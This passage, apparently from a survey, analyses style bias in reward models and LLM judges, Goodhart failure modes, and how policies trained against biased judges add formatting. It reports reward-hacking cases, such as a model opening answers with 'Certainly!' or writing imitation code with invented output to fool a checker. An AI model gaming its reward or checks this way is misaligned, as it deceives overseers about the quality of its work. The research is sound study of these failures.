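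The skew figures make the agreement on structure less impressive. People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and two judges who each independently pick it 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both sides choosing structure nearly every time, and it is little evidence that a reward model can tell whether a list makes an answer better or worse.

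The same calculation makes the reward models look worse on jargon. They chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would disagree on 49% of pairs, and they actually disagreed on more than 50%. The models therefore matched people's choices no better than chance. They did not share people's dislike of jargon, though they did not favour it either, since they picked it slightly less than half the time.

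The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. In one example, which asked about research on clarification questions, people preferred an answer that discussed specific methods. The preference model chose one with eight broad headings, such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", and little under any of them. That answer was both vague and formatted as a list, so both features may have influenced the choice.

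#### How firm the human standard is

The human votes are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues drop ties and fully split votes, then report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The lowest possible score is therefore 67%. Jargon scored 77.3%, which means the voters were unanimous on only about a third of the jargon pairs. They were unanimous on about 42% of the structure pairs and about 16% of the length pairs. With only three voters, another panel could easily have produced a different majority on many pairs, and this accounts for some of the measured disagreement between models and people.

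The instructions told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which may have made the structured version more attractive to them than to an ordinary reader. The researchers cast the votes on vagueness themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge, but they had already decided that vagueness was a flaw. For the step that should remove structure, the appendix gives an instruction to remove language that agrees with the user, which is probably a copying mistake. If the researchers used that instruction, both versions in a structure pair may have contained lists, and the results for structure would mean little.

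#### Where the preferences may come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Jargon shows how such an imbalance can mislead a model. People mostly rejected jargon when two versions of an answer were otherwise alike, but in the training data the answer with jargon won slightly more often than not. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the rewrites made the jargon more noticeable, while in ordinary answers it is mixed with other features. Knowledge is probably one of them, since people who understand a subject also tend to know its vocabulary. A reward model trained on that data has no direct way to learn that the jargon itself put readers off.

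The researchers also correlated the presence of each feature with people's choices and with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but the signs matter more than the ratio, because they show that on average people leaned slightly against these features while the reward models leaned toward them. The average also hides differences between features, since people liked structure but not jargon.

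### When polish outweighs correctness

A preference for polished writing does most harm when the polished answer is wrong. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested this preference using answers with deliberate flaws. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. The answers had factual errors, spelling mistakes, bad grammar or no flaw, and each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts" (people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4 and Claude-1.

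The results are Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. The answers are the 100-word versions, except in the second row.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
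| Correct, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors 90 points above correct answers in bad grammar, which gives the false answer a 63% chance of winning. The errors were not subtle. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Experts put the two kinds of answer in the opposite order by 216 points, and crowd workers barely distinguished them. The paper's summary says that judges rate factual errors more favourably than bad grammar, but this holds clearly only for the two language models. (The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rougher.)

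GPT-4 rated the correct answer 621 points above the one with major errors, a 97% chance of winning. When Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone, it also rated the ungrammatical answers 224 points above those with major errors, the reverse of its overall verdict. GPT-4 could identify the more accurate answer but still gave grammar more weight overall, although the judging prompt mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but not grammar. Crowd workers asked about accuracy alone rated answers with major errors about level with correct ones, which suggests that many of them had not checked.

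"Bad grammar" here meant English broken enough to be tiring to read, such as "get with plenty sleep", which a person might reasonably mark down. The experiment therefore shows heavy penalties for bad writing, but it does not show that a judge would pick an elegant false answer over a true one in ordinary competent prose. GPT-4 rated the plain correct answer above every flawed one, although its lead over an answer with one minor factual error was only 67 points.

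#### What an overall verdict rewards

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of GPT-4. They told the judge to give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as an overall verdict. They correlated each verdict with the overall score across a set of models, mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over four judges.

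| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it appears. The same judge gave both the style verdict and the overall verdict, and its overall preference could easily have shaped its verdict on style. Style is also the vaguest of the five criteria, so it is the easiest to score from a general impression. Correctness had a correlation of 0.88, and the figures compare whole models, so the better models may well be better at everything.

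Feuer and colleagues got better evidence by taking the highest-scoring model and altering all its answers in one way at a time. Changing one important fact in each answer by hand lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Compressing them as far as possible while keeping the facts lowered it by 63%, and making them bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%.

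The comparison is not quite even, because a wrong fact can be confined to one sentence while sarcasm runs through the whole answer. Users would also have good reason to dislike an obnoxious tone, even though the rewriting instructions ruled out anything offensive. To save money, the researchers used GPT-4o mini as the judge in this experiment, and a small model may have missed some of the false statements. The result for compression is harder to justify, because the compressed answers kept their factual claims and still lost far more than the false ones did.

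Verdicts of this kind can distort model rankings. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute the smaller model's rank to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that have right answers. The human votes correlated somewhat better with those benchmarks, at 0.65 and 0.68 respectively. Eight models are too few to be confident in any of these differences.

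The researchers also made a larger comparison using SOS-Bench, which they assembled from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with 152,380 questions. They report that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with its measures. This does not prove that style explains the difference, since a chat benchmark could also reward useful qualities that tests with fixed answers leave out. The altered answers are stronger evidence for that explanation.

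GPT-4, Claude-1 and GPT-4o mini are long out of date, and current judges should catch more factual errors. But the judges in Wu and Aji's experiment also gave grammar too much weight, and a more knowledgeable judge could do the same. The RM-Bench results above suggest a similar conflict between style and correctness in reward models, although length accounts for part of it.

### The writing style of particular models

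The features discussed so far have names, and researchers can add or remove them on purpose. A judge might also respond to a style that nobody has described. Language models differ in their phrasing, and reward models learn from answers that language models wrote, so Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's output.

They measured resemblance through probability. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text in its own manner gets a higher one. For an answer to a given prompt, the score under model m is

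s_m = log P_m(answer | prompt) / length of the answer in bytes

Commonplace text gets a high score from every model, so they subtracted the typical score from a panel of other models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

A positive value means the answer reads more like model m than like the rest of the panel. The researchers used ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They calculated this value for 4,800 answers by 24 models to real users' prompts, and correlated it with the scores from each of their five reward models. The table shows six of the ten language models.

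| Answer resembles | Allen Institute | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
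| Llama 2, 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

Most of these correlations are weak. Their average absolute value across the ten language models is about 0.1 for each reward model, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. The largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%. Significant correlations remained when Fein and colleagues varied the statistics and the make-up of the panel.

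They suggest that reward models may have picked up the stylistic signatures of the models whose answers fill the preference data. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B, against 0.17 with Llama 3.1, so the figures do not support the simpler idea that a reward model favours the language model it was built from. Preferences also varied within a model family. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the larger Qwen2.5 model and lower scores to answers that resembled the smaller one.

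That last pattern may reflect quality, since the larger Qwen2.5 model is much more capable than the smaller one and text that resembles its output may be better. Quality does not explain everything in the table, because DeBERTa rewarded resemblance to Llama 2 while the three Skywork models penalized it, though DeBERTa is also the least accurate of the five judges. To separate style from quality, researchers would need counterfactual pairs in which different language models express the same content in their own styles. Fein and colleagues used existing answers, which differ in content as well as style.

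## Random error or separate feature: what each account predicts

These judges make errors in favour of bold text, confident wording and polish. The harm this does in training depends on the kind of error. If the errors are random, training still improves the answers, but less than it improves their scores. If the errors follow a feature that the policy can add at will, the scores can rise while the answers get no better. Both are often called examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target.

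### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure in the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later defined them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional failure happens because selecting on a proxy also selects for the error in it. Suppose voters compare a hundred drafts and sometimes misread one or click the wrong button. The draft with the most votes is probably good, but it has probably also benefited from these mistakes, so it is somewhat worse than expected from its votes. Garrabrant considers this the most benign kind of failure, since the draft with the most votes is still the best one to pick.

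Causal failure involves a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. People who know a subject tend to write about it confidently, so confident answers may be right more often. Training a policy to sound confident changes its tone but does not teach it the subject.

In extremal failure, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. Bold type on three key terms helps a reader find them, but if half the words are bold, nothing stands out. A reward model trained only on answers with a little bold text has had no chance to learn this.

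Adversarial failure requires someone whose aim differs from the evaluator's. For example, a company that wants to rank high on a leaderboard may tune its model to voters' tastes, and a high rank is then weaker evidence of the model's quality than before.

If style bias is random error, it is a regressional Goodhart failure. If style is a separate feature that training can push on, the failure is causal or extremal, and on a leaderboard it can also be adversarial.

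### The arithmetic of random error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the regressional case. Let the proxy be quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed around zero. Then

expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%. An answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better, and the other 0.4 is luck. At 4 points, 3.2 are real. A noisier judge lowers the fraction (with an error variance of 1 it is a half), but quality keeps rising with the proxy.

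Training under a KL penalty gives an even more favourable result. The ideal policy reweights each answer by e^(score/β), which here equals e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). If the error is independent of quality, the second factor does not change how often each level of quality occurs. Average quality at a given β is therefore the same as with a perfect judge, and it always rises as the penalty weakens. However, the policy moves further from its starting point than it needs to.

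This argument assumes that extreme errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that quality can rise without limit if the error is independent and "light-tailed", meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks at least exponentially with its size. If the error is heavier-tailed, a policy can reach a very high proxy score while staying close to the starting model and producing answers no better than before. The researchers examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails.

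#### What happened to quality under optimization

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before quality suffers. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

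Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − γ × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − γ × log d)

The constants α and γ are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues write γ as β, but here β stands for the KL penalty. In best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

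They interpret the two constants as different failures. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so they read the gap between its slope and α as regressional failure. They attribute the downturn, γ, mostly to extremal failure, in which scores become less informative as the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model learned from. Consistent with this, γ was smaller for larger reward models. Well-behaved independent error cannot explain the downturn, because quality never falls under the regressional formula.

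Kwa and colleagues suggest that the downturn arises because error and quality are not independent, and they show that a little dependence is enough. In their example, a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet choosing only the highest-scoring answers favors middling ones with large positive errors. The paper says that as selection gets stricter, the average quality of the chosen answers approaches zero, the starting average. Working through the example gives a limit one standard deviation higher, but quality stops rising in either case. A style preference could have this effect if it swayed a judge only when the content was unremarkable.

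No experiment in Gao and colleagues' paper separates the causes, and they note that causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their data. They also use answer length to illustrate both causal and extremal failure. In the causal version, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to reward length and the policy adds words without adding information. In the extremal version, longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some point. A padded answer, or one full of bullets, could be an example of either.

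A further limitation is that these experiments measure quality by the gold model's scores, which can also be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring draft out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top draft out of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, so the proxy had made a mistake. The top draft out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. If the gold model scored bulleted answers higher and the proxy learned to do the same, these experiments would count extra bullets as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

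That omission also affects a remedy they discuss, collecting new comparisons during training. By their formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds with fresh labels adds γ × d × log k to the final gold score and leaves the α term unchanged. New labels can teach a reward model about unfamiliar text, but if the labelers prefer bold text, the new labels will reflect that preference too.

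### Style as a feature of its own

The alternative account gives style its own term:

proxy = quality + b × style

Here style is the amount of some feature, such as bold text, and b is the bonus the judge gives for each unit of it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens when a model is trained on a score of this form.

Suppose that the features of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed around zero. Collect them in a vector y, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly they vary together. The probability of y is then proportional to e^(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y). Let w be the list of reward weights, here 1 for quality and b for style. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability by e^(wᵀy/β), so the exponents add. Completing the square gives

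−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + wᵀy/β = −½ (y − Σw/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − Σw/β) + constant

The right-hand side describes a normal distribution with the same spread as before, but centred on Σw/β instead of zero. In words,

average shift in features = (covariance × reward weights) / penalty strength

For quality and style separately, with Cov for the covariance between them,

rise in quality = (Var(quality) + b × Cov) / β

rise in style = (Cov + b × Var(style)) / β

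If both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and b is 0.5, quality rises by 1/β and style by 0.5/β. The extra style adds 0.25/β to the proxy, so the proxy gains 1.25/β in total, 80% of it from quality. Random error with variance 0.25 gives the same split, because a bonus of 0.5 × style also has variance 0.25.

The match does not depend on the normal distribution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that under light optimization, any behaviour shifts by its covariance with the reward among the starting policy's answers, divided by β. If the error is uncorrelated with quality, the covariance of quality with the proxy is Var(quality), and the covariance of the proxy with itself is Var(quality) + Var(error). Quality's gain divided by the proxy's gain is then Gao and colleagues' fraction, whether the error comes from careless clicks or from a fondness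 for lists, so the first gains in training can't be used to distinguish the two accounts.

The two accounts' predictions can differ later if too much style does harm. Suppose the starting policy uses about the right amount of style on average, and an answer loses 0.8 × style² in quality as its style moves away from that amount. If the judge ignores this loss, quality rises by 1/β − 0.2/β².

| Penalty strength β | Proxy gain | Quality gain, random error | Quality gain, style harmful in excess |
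|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 10.00 | −10.00 |

At β = 10, quality makes up 80% of the proxy gain in one case and 78% in the other, a difference too small for any real experiment to detect. At β = 0.2, the policy with harmful style is no better than when it started, even though its proxy gain is five times what it was at β = 1. In this model d is proportional to 1/β, so the last column has the same shape as the best-of-n formula. The match is only suggestive, because the model describes training under a penalty, for which Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve.

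#### When style and quality go together

In real answers, style and quality are usually correlated, which makes a rise in style harder to interpret. If the correlation is 0.3 and the judge gives no bonus for style, style still rises by 0.3/β because better answers contain more of it. With a bonus of 0.5, it rises by 0.8/β. A policy that uses more lists after training may therefore not have exploited a bias in the judge.

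The correlation also changes how much of the gain is real. For correlated normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give quality's share of the proxy as

(Var(quality) + Cov) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2 × Cov)

where Cov is now the covariance between quality and the error. With the bonus of 0.5 it is 0.15, so the share is 1.15/1.55, or 74%. Quality itself rises by 1.15/β, more than the 1/β it would gain without the correlation, so in this case the bias speeds up improvement while making the score more misleading.

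A large error that is negatively correlated with quality has the opposite effect. If the error has variance 4 and its covariance with quality is −1.5, the share is −25%, and quality falls from the start. Jargon would have this effect if a judge rewarded it heavily and the worst answers used it most.

### Why a policy can learn an error

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are a fixed function of the text, even if they may look random in a small sample of answers. A policy that trains against the model for thousands of steps can learn to write text that triggers those errors. When a voter clicks carelessly, the next voter probably won't repeat the mistake, but once a reward model has fitted that click, the mistake becomes part of its scores.

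A fixed error is much easier for a policy to exploit when it recurs across prompts. For example, a policy can learn to exploit an error that depends on the presence of bold text, then do so on almost any prompt. If an error depends on the exact wording of one answer, best-of-n may happen to sample that answer, but the policy cannot use the error on other prompts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer. They added errors to the checker and trained models against it. When the checker made mistakes at random, training mostly took longer but reached a similar result. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with "Certainly!" and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word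 was "python", the model wrote imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" as the trigger and 0.6% with "python" as the trigger. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly, because a trigger that is rare at first can become universal.

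This checker gave full marks for the word "Certainly" alone, so once every answer contained it, every answer got the same reward and the model had nothing left to learn from. GPT-4 Turbo preferred this kind of affirmative opening in 89% of Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs, but the checker result may not carry over to preference judges. A reward model that adds a style bonus to its estimate of quality still ranks one "Certainly" answer above another, because both get the same bonus. Such a bias should waste some of the training without stopping it, unless the feature itself does damage, as the imitation code did.

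Random error can also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with none flipped. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30% flipped. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, though most of the studies concern checkers that have correct answers to compare against, not judges of taste.

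### Four tests

The two accounts differ on four questions that researchers can test.

| Question | If the error is random | If style is a separate feature |
|---|---|---|
| Does one nameable feature grow steadily during training? | Only as much as its link with quality explains | Yes, by more than that |
| Do independently trained judges share the preference? | No, each makes its own errors | Often, if it comes from people or data they have in common |
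| Does changing the feature alone move the score? | Up or down with no consistent direction | Mostly in one direction |
| Does quality eventually fall? | Not below its starting level | It can, if the feature does harm in excess |

Growth during training is the easiest prediction to observe, but interpreting it requires a baseline, such as a second run with a less biased judge. The absence of growth is weak evidence, because the policy may be exploiting a feature that nobody counted, such as a resemblance to another model's prose.

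The evidence on whether judges share preferences is mixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that training against one reward model did not raise the score from another trained on the same data, which suggests that many errors are specific to one model. Combining several reward models reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all of them made some of the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. Disagreement among judges can reveal errors specific to one judge, but not errors they all share. Adding more judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLM judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

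A policy can exploit a judge's preference even if other judges don't share it. In Zhang and colleagues' removal test, GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred emojis and FsfairX usually rejected them. A policy trained to score well with GPT-4 Turbo could still learn to add emojis. Agreement between judges is therefore better evidence of where a preference comes from than of whether it exists. It also determines whether a second judge would catch the problem.

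Changing one feature at a time is the most direct test. Bold text won at least 95% of the counterfactual pairs with most of the older judges, which could not happen if the error varied at random from one answer to the next. These win rates show that b is positive but not how large it is, and its size determines how far training will push a policy toward the feature. Editing answers after training gives a better idea of the size. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy trained against a model that grades reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its answers.

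If average quality falls below its starting level, independent error cannot be the whole explanation, because a better answer always needs a smaller error in its favor to reach a given score. A drop from a peak that stays above the starting level is weaker evidence, since an independent error with heavy tails can bring quality back down to where it started. If quality never falls, the separate-feature account could still be right, because a style bonus lowers quality only if the style does harm or tends to go with worse answers.

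A weakening correlation between score and quality proves even less. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that in the normally distributed case, as the score cutoff rises, the correlation among answers above it shrinks toward zero even while quality keeps improving. They call this outcome benign. In weak Goodhart, quality stays below its maximum, and in strong Goodhart, optimization drives it to its minimum. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't share the judge's preferences.

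### Objections to the categories

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the four kinds of failure often occur together, and their definitions do not always separate them. They discuss a metric with an extra cause that nobody noticed, which is the place of style in the formula above. They count the failure as regressional if the extra cause is distributed like the expected error, and as extremal if it is distributed differently. A bonus for bold text could therefore change category just because writers started using more bold, without any change in the judge or in how easily a policy could exploit it.

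The causal category has a similar problem. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal failure goes away when people only choose among cases that already exist. The ideal policy under a KL penalty meets this condition because it only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could have written. But a real policy may learn to put headings on answers that would almost never have had them, which is closer to an intervention. Gao and colleagues say causal failure happens "when we select against the proxy", so they evidently use the term more loosely than Garrabrant.

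*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional failure is not a case of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if taller players are better on average, selecting for height doesn't make it a worse guide. The post would reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond this unavoidable imprecision. On that narrower definition, the random-error account treats style bias as a source of imprecision and not as a Goodhart failure. This makes the disagreement clearer, because more accurate measurement would be enough to fix an imprecise judge, while a judge that rewards bullet points needs a change in what it rewards.

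A more basic objection is that a style users value on reflection is not an error. If readers would still value a feature at v per unit after thinking it over, only b − v is bias. If b and v are both 0.5, all of the proxy gain in the earlier example is real, instead of 80% of it. Votes can't show how large v is, because they record what people chose, not what they would endorse later. Lamparth and colleagues make the related point that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, so a feature that doesn't matter can look the same in the data as one that does. To estimate v, researchers would have to find out whether readers understood the answer, completed the task or noticed a mistake. The value of a feature also probably depends on how much of it there is. One list may help a reader while a fifth gets in the way, so lists would count as quality in small numbers and as error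 in large ones.

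## What training against a style-loving judge does to answers

A preference for formatting passes from the training data to the reward model, and from there to the policy's answers. Zhang and colleagues carried out both steps with a known amount of bias toward bold text and lists.

### A few hundred biased pairs

They started from UltraFeedback and kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than one point, which gave 71,600 pairs. They also deleted samples that contained bold text or lists, so that the data would not directly teach the reward model about either. Then they added a few counterfactual pairs with the formatted version marked as preferred. The paper gives the amounts added as percentages. If these are percentages of 71,600, they added about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs.

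For each mixture, they trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and ran the removal test on it. The table shows how often each reward model chose the version with the feature. The bold and list figures in each row come from separate reward models, except in the first row.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
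| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The smallest dose produced most of the effect for lists, and ten times as many pairs added only 8 more points. The effect for bold text rose slowly at first, then jumped between the 0.35% and 0.70% doses. With 200 test pairs per figure, the exact shape of either curve is uncertain, but the direction is the same at every dose. This supports the separate-feature account's prediction that changing the feature alone moves the score mostly in one direction.

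So few pairs can have so large an effect because the two answers in each pair Zhang and colleagues injected differ only in formatting, so the reward model has to score the formatting higher to reduce its penalty. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, and the model can reduce its penalty by learning any of them. The filtered data also contained no pairs in which the formatted answer lost, and such pairs would have counteracted the effect. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how few injected pairs it takes to plant a bias in clean data, but a poorer guide to how large a natural imbalance has to be to produce one.

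Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model by the same recipe without deleting anything or adding biased pairs, which makes it a better guide to the effect of natural data. It chose bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. Yet bold text is rare in UltraFeedback, and they had found its preferences for formatting weaker than those in the other collections they counted.

With filtered data, the reward model still slightly preferred bold text, choosing it in 115 of 200 pairs (57.5%). That is just outside the range that chance usually produces, so the preference may be real but is hard to distinguish from noise. The preference may come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model the reward model started from, which already used a lot of bold text in its answers.

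### From the scores to the answers

The next step was to optimize answers against four of these reward models: the filtered one, one with added list pairs, one with added bold pairs and one with both. The simplest test was best-of-n with drafts from Llama 3 8B Instruct. As the number of drafts grew, all four reward models more often selected answers with bold text and lists. With the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

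That is a modest rise for a judge that chose the bold version in 83% of removal pairs. Suppose each draft has a 42.8% chance of containing bold text, and a bold draft beats a plain one 83% of the time. The better of just two drafts would then be bold 59% of the time:

0.428² + 2 × 0.428 × 0.572 × 0.83 = 0.59

The actual figure stayed below this even with more drafts. One reason may be that separate drafts also differ in content, and the bonus for bold text was small compared with those differences. Another possible reason is that drafts for the same prompt tend to share a format, so the judge has fewer chances to choose between bold and plain text. The win rate in the removal test can therefore be high while the effect on the answers that best-of-n selects is limited.

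Zhang and colleagues then trained policies offline with DPO, using only answers from the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt became a preference pair. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model. Compared with the filtered reward model, the one with added bold pairs led to more bold text, and the one with added bold and list pairs led to more of both.

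#### Why the filtered reward model also raised formatting

The filtered reward model's preference data contained no formatted answers, yet the policy trained against it still used more formatting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting such answers is not enough to solve the problem. The reward model's slight remaining preference for bold text could explain the rise in bold, but a similar preference can't explain the rise in lists, because the model ranked the list version higher in only 51% of removal pairs.

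A likelier cause is some other quality that correlates with lists. For instance, preferred answers in UltraFeedback were longer on average, so the filtered reward model may have learned to reward length or thoroughness, and Llama's longer answers probably contain more lists. The answers with lists may also have been better. In either case, lists would correlate with high scores, and according to the covariance result from Shapira and colleagues, that is enough for optimization to add more lists.

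The filtered run is therefore a useful baseline for the prediction about growth. The formatting it added could have come from a link between formatting and quality or length. The extra formatting under the biased reward models is better evidence of a separate feature, because those models differed only in the injected pairs.

### Why online training adds more formatting

Online methods collect new answers from the policy as it changes. To compare them with offline DPO, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only from demonstrations and rarely used bold text. They used 60,000 prompts and the reward model that had both biases. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, with the newest policy writing the answers for each round. They also trained a policy with PPO.

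The last two rows show public models that other groups trained from the same starting model, using reward models trained on more preference data and no injected pairs. The win rate is length-corrected and comes from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last three columns show scores on tests with checkable answers.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Win rate | GSM8K, school maths | MATH, competition maths | HumanEval, coding |
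|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% | 30.9% | 64.0% |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% | 30.6% | 67.7% |

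Iterative DPO increased the share of answers with bold text from about one in 270 to more than one in four. The iterative policy used about as much formatting after its first 20,000 prompts as the offline DPO policy did after 60,000, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between them.

A formula from Shapira and colleagues helps to explain why new answers matter. If a share p of the starting model's answers has some feature, the ideal policy changes that share by

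p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

Here M₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over answers with the feature, M₀ is the average over answers without it, and M is the average over all answers. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when half the answers have the feature and close to zero when almost none do. Training therefore has little effect on how common a feature is while it is rare, and more effect as it spreads.

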